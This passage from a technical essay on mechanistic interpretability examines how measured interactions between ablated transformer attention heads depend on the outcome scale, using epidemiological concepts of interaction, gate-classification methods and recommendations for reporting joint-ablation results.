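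Dupic and colleagues prefer to first ask whether there is any reason to expect a curved response. They would measure the instrument's response directly where possible, check that the data lie within its range, look for particular interactions that could have caused the curve, and keep a transformation only if it makes the model more concise. In language models, measuring the response is easy for probability because the conversion from logits is already known.

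That leaves any curve in the margin itself, which self-repair makes hard to interpret. Suppose two heads each contribute 2 to the margin, and a later component restores 70% of the first 2 units lost and nothing beyond that. Removing one head lowers the margin by 0.6 and removing both lowers it by 2.6, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. The drop depends only on the total contribution removed, so one increasing curve fits every combination exactly and leaves no interaction. Yet the superadditivity comes entirely from a component inside the network, and more data from the same ablations would not reveal that.

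Researchers could test whether later components produce the curve by rerunning the ablations with those components frozen, as Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads. If the curve straightens, those components produced it. Geneticists can seldom hold the rest of a cell fixed in this way while they change one protein.

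## What a surviving interaction shows about joint computation

Suppose that two heads interact in the logits and that no plausible change of scale removes the interaction. It is tempting to conclude that they compute something together. That argument has three steps:

1. The joint damage differs from the sum of the separate damages.
2. The outcome scale did not create the difference.
3. So the heads compute something together.

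Four runs are enough to check step 1, and the earlier sections were about step 2. But step 3 also requires that heads with unrelated functions always have additive effects on the logits. This assumption fails because normalisation can make the effects of any two heads interact.

An interaction between two heads in the logit difference is evidence that their effects combine somewhere in the model, either because one head's input depends on the other's output or because a later nonlinear operation receives both outputs. It doesn't show where the effects combine or whether combining them is useful for the task.

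### Statistical and biological interaction

Epidemiologists have argued about the same step since at least the early 1980s. In *Biological Models and Statistical Interactions*, Siemiatycki and Thomas (1981) used the multistage theory of cancer, in which a cell must go through several changes before it becomes malignant. The risk is roughly proportional to the product of the rates of these changes. As an invented example, suppose there are two stages, each with a rate of 1, and two carcinogens that each add 2 to the rate of one stage.

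| | Neither carcinogen | One | Both | Interaction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act on the same stage | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Each acts on a different stage | 1 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | +4 |

In both rows, each carcinogen has the same effect on its stage whether or not the other is present. Yet the risks interact when the carcinogens act on different stages and add when they act on the same one. Someone who took additive risks as a sign of separate mechanisms would therefore conclude the opposite of what is true.

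Thompson (1991) argued more generally, in *Effect Modification and the Limits of Biological Inference from Epidemiologic Data*, that observed risks can rule out few causal systems, and that researchers would learn little about how a disease arises by ruling those out.

VanderWeele and Knol also distinguish statistical interaction from a more mechanistic kind, in which some people would get a disease if they had both exposures but not if they had only one. *The Identification of Synergism in the Sufficient-Component-Cause Framework* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2007) shows when average risks are enough to prove that such people exist. In this framework, a person gets a disease when any complete set of contributing causes is present. If someone would get it with both exposures but not with just one, at least one of these sets must contain both exposures, which is called a sufficient-cause interaction.

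Let D₁₁ be 1 if a person would get the disease with both exposures and 0 otherwise, and define D₁₀, D₀₁ and D₀₀ in the same way for the first exposure alone, the second alone and neither. The expression D₁₁ − D₁₀ − D₀₁ is positive only for a person with D₁₁ = 1 and D₁₀ = D₀₁ = 0. So if the average risks satisfy

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0,

there must be such people. If neither exposure ever prevents the disease, a weaker condition is enough:

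p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ > 0.

This works because anyone who would get the disease with neither exposure would then also get it in the other three conditions, and so contributes 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

The lung cancer data in the section on scales meet the stricter condition, since 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 = 0.0288. If those risks reflect the effects of smoking and asbestos rather than other differences between the groups, at least 2.9% of people would get lung cancer with both exposures but not with either one alone.

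### Observing all four outcomes on one prompt

VanderWeele and Robins needed inequalities because nobody can observe the same person as both a smoker and a non-smoker. With a transformer, a researcher can run the same prompt with neither head ablated, with each ablated alone, and with both ablated. If the exposures are the two ablations and the outcome is a wrong answer, a prompt has a sufficient-cause interaction when the model answers correctly with either head ablated alone but wrongly with both ablated. The researcher can count these prompts directly.

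Counting also finds cases that the inequalities miss. Suppose that 10% of prompts fail only when both heads are ablated, 20% fail whenever at least one is ablated, and the rest never fail. Then p₁₁ is 0.30, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are 0.20, and p₀₀ is zero. Both inequalities give −0.10, even though 10% of prompts qualify.

This is better evidence than any epidemiologist could have, but it still doesn't establish a shared computation. The two invented heads from the first section meet the condition at a margin of 4, even though their contributions to the margin are additive. The interaction comes from a threshold in the comparison of two logits, which happens after the network has computed them.

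When the intact model's margin is 2, removing either of the same two heads makes the answer wrong. The correct answer then requires both heads, so they have a sufficient-cause interaction for success rather than failure.

The error at a margin of 4 does require both ablations, but this does not imply that the two ablated components took part in one process.

### Different circuits, identical runs

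Going back to a graded outcome removes the threshold, but the ambiguity remains. In the next table, the first three circuits produce identical sets of four margins, and the last three also match one another.

| Circuit | How it works | Intact | Either head removed | Both removed | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | A adds 2 to the margin. B, in a later layer, adds 1 while A is present and 2 once A is gone. | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
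| Shared later reader | Each head writes 1 to a direction that only a later MLP reads. For a total of x, the MLP adds 2x − max(0, x − 1) to the margin. | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Shared normaliser | Each head writes 1 along the margin direction. The stream also has a length of 1.69 at right angles to it. The model divides by the stream's total length and multiplies by 3.93. | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Serial steps | A adds 1 to the margin. B, in a later layer, adds 2 while A is present and 1 once A is gone. | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
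| Shared later reader | As above, but the MLP adds x + max(0, x − 1). | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shared normaliser | Each head writes 1 along the margin direction and cancels 2.83 of the 5.66 that the rest of the model writes at right angles to it. The multiplier is 3. | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When heads A and B are substitutes or serial steps, B reads A's output. When they share a reader, neither reads the other's output, and a third component combines the two. It seems reasonable to call all three cases joint computation, although they are quite different kinds. When the heads interact through a shared normaliser, no component has learned to combine their outputs, and the interaction is a by-product of rescaling the whole residual stream.

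### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues get further by examining the connections into one receiving component at a time. In their toy model of the three gates, two heads each output 1, and a later activation function m reads their sum x:

- AND: m(x) = max(0, x − 1), which is 1 only if both heads are present.
- OR: m(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is 1 if at least one is present.
- ADDER: m(x) = max(0, x), with the output of one head raised to 1.5 so that the two contributions differ.

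*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had already used this OR gate to show that its search methods failed to find both inputs. Neither head reads the other's output in any of these gates, and changing only the later function turns an AND gate into an OR gate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that a head can also behave like part of an AND gate when it depends on an earlier head. So a correct gate label doesn't show whether one head reads the other's output.

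To tell the gates apart, Chen and colleagues search for important connections twice. One search starts from a run on the clean prompt and corrupts connections. The other starts from a run on a corrupted prompt and restores them. Corrupting one input to an OR gate changes little, and so does restoring one input to an AND gate.

| Gate | Corrupting finds both inputs | Restoring finds both inputs |
|---|---|---|
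| AND | Yes | No |
| OR | No | Yes |
| ADDER | Yes | Yes |

Connections found only by the corrupting search therefore count as AND, those found only by the restoring search count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER. Some methods find one of the two inputs where the table has "No". For example, a search that tests connections one at a time will discard the first input it tests to an OR gate. The second input then becomes essential, so the order of testing determines which one the search keeps.

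On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the gate labels fit the known roles of the heads fairly well. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that an induction head needed together. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The frequency of each gate depended heavily on the search method. One method found about equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another found far more ADDER connections than AND or OR connections.

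However, the searches measure importance in KL divergence, which can make an ADDER look like either of the other gates. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, that heads A and B each contribute 2.5 to the margin, and that the corrupted prompt changes only these two contributions. A connection counts as important if changing it alone produces a divergence above 0.3.

| Clean margin | Corrupted margin | KL from corrupting one head | KL from restoring one head | Resulting label |
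|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 0.138 | 0.716 | OR |
| 1 | −4 | 0.716 | 0.138 | AND |

The heads' effects on the margin are additive in both rows, so each label comes from where the clean and corrupted runs lie on the probability curve. Chen and colleagues noticed a related problem. ADDER connections end up in the wrong class if one search returns many more connections than the other, so they give both circuits the same number of connections. This corrects an overall imbalance, but a particular pair can still be misclassified if its effect is larger in one direction than in the other.

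They also checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same receiver. Removing one from an OR gate had little effect, removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, and removing two from an ADDER did much more than removing one. But this check also used KL divergence. The pair in the first row would look like an OR gate again, because its joint divergence is more than four times the sum of the two separate divergences. Repeating both searches with the logit difference would show how many labels depend on the metric.

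*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how circuits change in post-training, uses the same procedure. It treats every gate as starting in state 1 and switching to 0 under ablation. This keeps the logic simple, but a real head's output can take intermediate values, and a later component may respond to them in ways that no single gate describes.

### Three inputs and one pair score

A pair of heads may also interact only because of a third. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that signed pair scores fail in a simple case of this kind. They want to separate what an input contributes uniquely, what it shares with other inputs (redundancy) and what it contributes only in combination with them (synergy).

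One example is a model that perfectly computes the three-way XOR, or parity, of random bits. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A researcher hides a bit by replacing it with a random one. If even one bit is hidden, the model's average output is ½, whatever the other two are.

If every bit starts hidden, revealing any two gives an interaction of ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. Indices that keep each order of interaction separate, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, therefore give every pair a score of zero. Other indices average a pair's score over the states of the remaining inputs. The score is 0 when the third bit is hidden and +½ or −½ when it is visible, depending on the right answer, so the Shapley interaction index gives each pair +¼ or −¼.

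Aghilar and colleagues replace the pair score with three numbers for each input. They define an input's gain as the fall in squared error when it is revealed, and calculate this gain in every context, meaning every combination of other visible inputs. Then

- uniqueness U is the smallest gain in any context,
- redundancy R is the gain with nothing else visible, minus U,
- synergy S is the largest gain, minus the gain with nothing else visible.

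In a three-bit parity task, revealing a bit reduces the expected error only if the other two are already visible, in which case the error falls from ½ to 0. Each bit therefore has U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½.

The paper describes its theorem as proof of an exact failure in this system, not of a universal impossibility. The zero scores are a problem because every pair score is also zero in an additive model, where the inputs have positive uniqueness and no synergy, so the score cannot distinguish two opposite situations.

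Because ablation starts from the intact model, it can make a three-way interaction look like a pairwise one. If the task is to compute the parity of three bits, each carried by a different head, accuracy is 1 when the model is intact and ½ when one or more heads are removed. Removing A, B or both therefore lowers accuracy by ½, and I(A,B), the damage from removing both minus the sum of the separate damages, is −½. An AND gate between A and B gives the same result if the model guesses whenever either head is missing. Measuring I(A,B) again with the third head removed from every run distinguishes the two cases, because the parity interaction falls to 0 and the AND interaction stays at −½.

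Aghilar and colleagues also applied their method to ten heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used mean ablation and tested all 1,024 combinations of present and absent heads on five samples of prompts. The loss was the negative logit difference rather than the theorem's squared error, so conversion to probability can't have created the interactions. For each pair, they report the largest positive interaction in any context as synergy and the largest negative interaction as redundancy. They use the adding sign, so their "synergy" means subadditive damage, the opposite of what it means in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*.

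| Pairs of heads | Mean synergy (subadditive damage) | Mean redundancy (superadditive damage) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token with S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token with induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The first two rows have the same sign as the subadditive pairings of S-inhibition heads that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. Serial steps would explain both rows. The third row is the expected result if duplicate token heads and induction heads provide the same signal in two ways.

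The paper also claims that pairs with the same role are mainly redundant, but the last two rows contradict this. In a larger analysis of 26 heads, redundancy does come out ahead for both name movers (0.236 against 0.203) and S-inhibition heads (0.158 against 0.148). These results support the claim only weakly, because the margins are small and each figure averages the most extreme values that pairs reached in any context.

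Measuring a pair in many contexts improves on measuring it in one, but it can't identify the circuit because U, R and S are calculated from ablation runs alone. The substitutes, the shared reader and the shared normaliser with margins of 3, 2, 2 and 0 would all have the same U, R and S.

### Seven superadditive cases in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, cites a lack of superadditive damage as evidence that Geneformer has no higher-order gates. Geneformer is an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated features rather than heads, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to extract the features from the model's activations. The study tested eight triplets of features in 200 cells each, removing the features one at a time, in pairs and all together,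 and measured the effects on features in layer 17.

Of 5,000 affected target features, 4,703 (94.1%) responded subadditively to the triple ablation, 290 additively and 7 superadditively. Kendiukhov concludes that the circuits contain no higher-order gates that require several features at once.

An AND gate produces subadditive damage. If a target needs all three features, removing any one of them does the full damage of 1, and so does removing all three, so the joint damage is a third of the sum of the individual damages. Superadditive damage would instead point to features that can replace one another. Its near absence is therefore evidence against backups rather than against AND gates.

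The data suggest that pure three-way AND gates are not typical. Such a gate would give a ratio of joint to summed damage of 0.33, but triplets from the same biological pathway averaged 0.59. An AND gate combined with some direct contributions could produce that ratio, and so could features acting in series. Each triplet had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, with the same or related biological labels, so the earlier features may feed the later ones.

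The outcome scale also favours subadditivity. Kendiukhov measured each effect as the absolute value of Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations with and without the ablation, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose that removing three features changes a target's signed Cohen's d by +0.6, +0.5 and −0.3, and that these changes add exactly. The joint effect is 0.8, but the absolute effects sum to 1.4, giving a ratio of 0.57. When signed effects add exactly, taking absolute values can make them look subadditive but never superadditive. This is the same problem as with KL divergence, and keeping the signs would solve it.

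Kendiukhov also reports that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, because the ratio falls from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets. Pairwise interactions alone can produce such a fall. If every pair has a ratio of r and there is no interaction beyond pairs, the ratio for a triplet is 2r − 1, which is 0.48 when r is 0.74. The observed 0.59 is higher, so taken at face value, the three-way interaction is positive and makes the joint damage larger than the pairs alone would predict.

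### Synergy as information

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (January 2026), two heads carry synergistic information if their activity together predicts something that neither predicts alone. For example, if two heads carry independent random bits, neither bit alone predicts their parity, but the two together determine it. Information is redundant if either head alone provides it. The paper finds more synergy in the middle layers of language models and more redundancy in the early and late layers.

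Whether two heads carry redundant or synergistic information does not determine how their ablations interact. Suppose that two heads carry the same bit and each uses it to add 1 to the right answer's margin. Their information is redundant, but the damage from removing both is additive. If a later component instead needs only one copy of the bit, the information is just as redundant, but the damage is superadditive. If two heads jointly determine a parity that no later component computes, they have synergistic information about it, but removing them may do no damage.

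The paper reports that ablating components with higher synergy scores changes the model's behaviour more. This is evidence that those components matter. Testing whether they interact requires comparing the effect of ablating them jointly to the effects of ablating each one separately, and a high synergy score cannot replace that comparison.

### Evidence that one head reads another

To show that the two heads share a computation, a researcher has to find where their effects meet and intervene there. This makes the six invented circuits above easy to tell apart. The next table gives the interaction that remains when a researcher repeats the four runs while holding one part of the model at its intact value. B stays fixed except in the runs that ablate it.

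| Circuit | B held fixed | Later MLP held fixed | Divisor held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes or serial steps | 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shared later reader | Unchanged | 0 | Unchanged |
| Shared normaliser | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |

Gong and colleagues ran a test of this type when they froze backup heads. In a real model, several of these mechanisms may operate at once, so each intervention may remove only part of the interaction. Freezing a random component of the same kind gives a baseline for how much the interaction changes anyway.

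Holding B fixed also blocks every influence on B, including effects of A that reach it through other components. Path patching is more selective because it changes A's output only as one chosen later component receives it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends it for separating two structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the model's output only through B. In the other, A also affects the model's output directly, while B receives A's output and boosts or cancels its signal.

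The guide also suggests using a quantity inside the model as the outcome, such as how strongly a name mover attends to the indirect object. This can provide direct evidence that one head uses another's output. Wang and colleagues identified the S-inhibition heads by patching only the paths into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. The patching changed how strongly the name movers attended to the two names. This result is much stronger evidence of a shared computation than any difference between joint and summed damage, because it identifies the sender, the receiver and the signal's effect on the receiver.

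An attention pattern is weaker evidence without an intervention. It shows which positions a head attends to, but many earlier components may have written to the residual stream at those positions.

Attention weights have a similar problem of scale, because a head computes a score for each position and converts the scores to weights with a softmax, just as the model converts logits to probabilities. If two S-inhibition heads each lower a name mover's score for "John" by a fixed amount, their effects on its attention weights will generally not add. To test whether two heads jointly control a third, researchers should therefore measure the difference between the third head's scores for the two names before the softmax.

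## Choosing and reporting an outcome scale

The best outcome scale depends on what the researcher wants to know. A scale that works for predicting how often an ablated model will fail may not work for explaining how two heads combine.

### Counting failures

Epidemiologists deciding whom to treat usually compare differences in risk, because these show how many people a treatment would help. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. The drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in the first group and from 4% to 9% in the second. Using all the doses would therefore cure three extra people in the first group or five in the second. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), so a health service that relied on ratios would treat that group and cure fewer people. The EQUATOR Network's *12b. Statistical methods*, a guide to reporting observational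 studies, describes a consensus in favour of the additive scale for such decisions.

Suppose an engineer wants to delete two heads to make a model cheaper to run. Deleting either one lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, and deleting both lowers it by 6. The engineer should care about the 4 points beyond the sum of the separate drops, even if they come entirely from the threshold in the accuracy metric. Accuracy is the right measure if the model always outputs its top token. If the model samples its answers, the probability of the right answer is the better measure because its average is the expected share of correct answers.

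The main objection to these measures is that they depend heavily on the prompts. A harder set of prompts can reverse the sign of an interaction, and floor and ceiling effects can hide the interaction.

One argument for ratios is that they vary less from study to study. VanderWeele and Knol cite an analysis of 125 meta-analyses, each of which pooled several studies. Effects differed significantly between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as risk differences, but in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that the tests may have had less power to detect variation in odds ratios. An ablation researcher could likewise prefer the scale on which a head's effect varies least between prompts, since that effect should be easier to predict on new prompts. But this criterion would also favor a saturated scale, because the measured effect would be zero on every prompt.

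### Explaining the computation

The logit difference is the best-justified metric for studying what heads write to the output, because the logits are nearly a sum of the components' contributions. Its main weakness is that it ignores all but two tokens. If removing both heads makes the model answer "the" instead of either name, the logit difference may not change.

Extending the logit difference to more tokens takes some care. For the task of completing a year, Zhang and Nanda summed the logits of all later years and subtracted the sum for all earlier ones. This score is linear in the logits, so additive effects remain additive. But if the starting year ends in 45, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so raising every logit by 1 raises the score by 9 without changing any probability. Subtracting averages instead of sums avoids this problem.

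Log-probability matches the training objective, so a head's effect on it measures the head's contribution to that objective. Log-probability also extends to answers of several tokens, because the tokens' log-probabilities add. However, training minimizes total loss over a large amount of text, which gives no reason to expect heads to contribute additively to the loss on a single prompt.

KL divergence can be computed without choosing an answer, so it is convenient for ordinary text. But it doesn't show the direction of a change, so heads whose logit effects are additive will often interact on this scale.

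McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, compared KL divergence with loss for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. On ordinary text, when earlier layers predict a repeat of a previous word, this head lowers that word's logit. They mean-ablated the head's direct path to the logits and its indirect paths through later components. Most of its effect on the loss came through the direct path, and the KL divergence tended to rise with the loss. They used KL divergence for the rest of their main analysis, partly because a value of zero clearly means that the output hasn't changed.

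There is a reason to expect this agreement on ordinary text. Let q(v) be the true frequency with which token v comes next in a given context. Ablating S raises the expected loss by Σ q(v)·ln[P_∅(v)/P_S(v)]. The KL divergence has the same formula with P_∅ in place of q, so

rise in loss − KL = Σᵥ [q(v) − P_∅(v)]·ln[P_∅(v)/P_S(v)].

If the intact model predicted every token with its true frequency, the increase in loss after an ablation would equal the KL divergence from the intact model, and the two would give the same interactions. GPT-2 only approximates these frequencies. The gap is large on the indirect object task, where the indirect object is always correct but the model gives it a probability of only about 48%. Removing head 10.7 raises the margin and probably lowers the loss, but it still counts as damage under KL divergence.

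McDougall and colleagues also restricted the head's output to the part that suppresses the attended word, and its input to what it reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next. Separately, these restrictions produced 18.9% and 4.8% of the KL divergence caused by removing the head's direct effect. Together they produced 23.1%, close to the sum of 23.7%. If the logit changes add, they must be nearly uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The paper's main text reports these effects only in KL divergence, so it doesn't show whether they also add on other scales.

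### Which heads each metric found in 2023

Zhang and Nanda make the most direct comparison of probability with logit difference. In 500 indirect object prompts, they corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its embedding. In the corrupted run, they then restored one head at a time to its output on the clean prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

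| Heads detected | Probability, name replaced | Logit difference, name replaced | Probability, noise | Logit difference, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (of 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads (of 4) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Negative name movers (of 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Induction heads (of 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither metric found the whole circuit. Probability missed one negative name mover, head 11.10, whose effect was −0.022 when a head needed about −0.027 to count as detected. The effect could hardly have been more negative, because the right name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03 and a probability can't fall below zero. With noise, that average was 0.13, which left enough room to detect both negative name movers. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average was 0.0005, and probability detected neither head, but the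 logit difference could still detect them.

The same floor would distort a joint measurement. If restoring each of two heads alone lowered the probability by 0.022, the separate effects would sum to 0.044. Restoring both could lower it by at most 0.03, so the joint effect could not exceed 0.68 of the sum, regardless of how the heads interacted.

Zhang and Nanda recommend avoiding probability because it can miss components that hurt performance. This advice matters less for ablations that start from the intact model, because the correct name then has a probability of about 0.48, and removing a harmful head can raise it substantially.

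The results also depended on which tokens they corrupted. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, the logit difference detected all three name movers and both negative ones, whether they added noise or replaced the names. KL divergence detected the three name movers but neither negative one. Probability detected the same three with noise, but only head 9.9 when they replaced the names.

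In GPT-2 XL, the choice of metric changed where factual recall seemed to happen. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and compared the total effect at the last token of the subject's name with that at the middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the name, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large as at the middle tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times as large in logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect in probability but the smaller one in logit difference.

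Probability was sometimes a cleaner measure than the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda used noise on a task about completing Python documentation, the results were quite noisy for every metric except probability.

Both 2023 papers mainly compare metrics for single components. The joint-ablation studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed in earlier sections mostly report an interaction on one scale. Aghilar and colleagues, Vaidvanathan and colleagues, and Khemais used the logit difference, while the study of sycophancy heads used KL divergence. Their published results therefore don't show how often the sign of an interaction changes with the metric in a real model. Researchers could check this without extra ablations, since every outcome metric can be computed from the same four sets of logits.

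### What to report about a pair

Epidemiologists had a similar reporting problem. VanderWeele and Knol describe a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% of the studies assessed interaction but only one reported it on the additive scale. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) proposed a standard set of tables to address such gaps. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* (2022) found that reporting on relative scales alone was also common in 52 articles on randomised trials.

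They recommend comparing all four groups with a single reference group and reporting the interaction on both scales, with confidence intervals. In ablation, the intact run is the natural reference. Suppose a paper reports only that removing B causes 0.1 of damage when A is present and 0.3 when A has been removed. The interaction is +0.2, but readers can't tell whether removing A alone hurts, helps or does nothing, so they can't check whether a change of scale could remove the interaction.

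Reporting the raw outcomes also prevents misleading percentages. VanderWeele and Knol describe two groups with the same additive interaction, 0.02, but baseline risks of 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing by the baseline makes the interaction look twice as large in the second group. Dividing each model's interaction by that model's intact margin could mislead in the same way.

Their last item is the list of confounding factors that the analysis adjusted for. Ablation researchers assign the "exposures" directly, so it is more useful for them to report what replaced each head's output. Aghilar and colleagues point out that the choice of replacement values defines the quantity being estimated. For example, zero ablation of some of the sycophancy heads did several times as much damage as mean ablation.

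The sample report below is for two invented heads on 200 prompts, each with two possible answers. Half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 3.25 ± 0.24 | 2.05 ± 0.24 | 2.45 ± 0.24 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | +0.50 ± 0.07 |
| Mean probability | 0.905 ± 0.012 | 0.776 ± 0.028 | 0.827 ± 0.022 | 0.629 ± 0.035 | +0.068 ± 0.003 |
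| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% ± 7 | +50 ± 7 points |
| Margin, each easy prompt | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Margin, each hard prompt | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 |

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main scale | Margin, chosen before the runs |
| Ablation | Mean output over 1,000 other prompts with the same template, at every position |
| Normalisation | Free to change |
| Controls | 20 other pairs with single damages within 0.1 of A's and B's |
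| Interactions of the controls, in margin | −0.12 to +0.15 |

The last two rows of the first table show that all of the interaction in the margin comes from the easy prompts, but every answer that becomes wrong belongs to a hard prompt, where the heads don't interact in the margin. Someone who saw only the averages could easily mistake the interaction between the heads for the cause of the loss of accuracy.

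Results on real prompts would need a histogram instead of two rows, because a few prompts can dominate an average. McDougall and colleagues found that half of head 10.7's benefit to the loss came from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect.

The interval for the interaction comes from calculating I on each prompt. It is ±0.07, whereas treating the four mean margins as independent would give ±0.45, because the four runs share prompts and much of the variation between prompts cancels in the subtraction. When the replacement values are random, Aghilar and colleagues similarly give all four runs the same random draws. They prove that this reduces the variance if the covariances between runs that differ by one component add up to more than the covariances between runs that differ by both.

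Control pairs need heads that do about as much damage when ablated individually as the heads in the pair being studied, because the part of an interaction that comes from a curved scale grows with the product of the two individual damages. Pairs of unimportant heads would show almost no interaction on any scale, so nearly any pair of important heads would seem to interact unusually strongly by comparison.

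Naming the main scale in advance matters because two heads that both have an effect will interact on some scale, so a researcher who chooses the scale afterwards can always find an interaction. To let readers check other scales, a researcher could publish four numbers per run for each prompt: the logits of the right answer, the chosen wrong answer and the strongest rival, and the logarithm of the softmax denominator. These give the logit difference, probability, log-probability and accuracy. Adding the KL divergence of each ablated run makes 19 numbers per prompt, or 3,800 for the whole example.

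### Recomputing the jet-tagger results

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the particle-physics study from the first section, gives the joint damage and the sum of the two single damages for all 15 pairs of six heads. We can recover each head's single damage from these sums. The three sums for pairs among heads 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 determine the damages for those heads, and subtracting these from the other sums gives the rest. The table shows seven of the pairs, with damages measured in mean logit difference on jets produced by top quarks.

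| Heads | Single damages | Summed damage | Joint damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.5125, 0.7315 | 2.244 | 0.732 | −1.512 |
| 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.7375, 1.4985 | 2.236 | 0.738 | −1.498 |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.6375, 1.4985 | 2.136 | 0.638 | −1.498 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.7375, 0.6375 | 1.375 | 0.638 | −0.738 |
| 0.1 and 1.3 | 1.5125, 1.4985 | 3.011 | 2.570 | −0.441 |
| 0.1 and 3.3 | 1.5125, 0.5445 | 2.057 | 1.725 | −0.332 |
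| 1.3 and 3.3 | 1.4985, 0.5445 | 2.043 | 2.019 | −0.024 |

The first four rows are the only pairs with both heads in the same layer. In each, the joint damage equals the smaller of the two single-head damages, to the published precision. Taken at face value, the results for heads 0.1 and 0.2 would mean that removing head 0.1 does a lot of damage when head 0.2 is present and none when it is gone. They would also mean that removing head 0.2 does damage when head 0.1 is present but raises the margin by 0.78 when it is gone.

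The study interprets the first three of these pairs as its strongest cases of redundancy. But such exact agreement in all four pairs seems unlikely to be a property of the network. The same result would appear if the code had masked only one of the two heads. A rerun could show whether this happened, but the published figures can't. Testing for sign reversal would not catch such an error, because these are the only pairs in the table whose interactions would remain under any increasing function of the mean margin.

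The 11 pairs that span two layers have much smaller interactions, from −0.441 to +0.020. A change of scale could remove any one of them, but the last two rows show that no single scale can remove them all. Removing 0.1 does slightly more damage than removing 1.3, but removing 0.1 and 3.3 together does 0.294 less damage than removing 1.3 and 3.3 together. The matched-pairs argument therefore implies that at least one of these two pairs interacts on any common scale. The interacting pair is probably 0.1 and 3.3, since the other is almost additive in the logits. The study's path patching fits this, because restoring 0.1 changed the output of 3.3 by 1.351, compared with 0.754 for restoring 1.3. Heads 0.1 and 3.3 may therefore be successive steps in a computation.

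The table of pairs has no confidence intervals, but the study reports that the damage from single ablations varied across five separately trained models, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much variation, interactions of −0.024 and +0.020 are too small to interpret. The gap of 0.294 is much larger, but the figures don't show whether it would recur in the other models.

Readers also can't convert the results to another scale, because the study reports only mean logit differences. For top-quark jets, the mean is about 3.7 one layer before the output. If every such jet had exactly this logit difference in the intact model, removing 0.1 and 1.3 together would lower the probability of the right answer by 0.220, while the separate falls would sum to 0.152. The combined damage would then be 1.45 times the sum in probability, compared with 0.85 times the sum in logit difference, so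 the sign of the interaction would reverse. Whether it actually reverses depends on how the logit differences vary from jet to jet.
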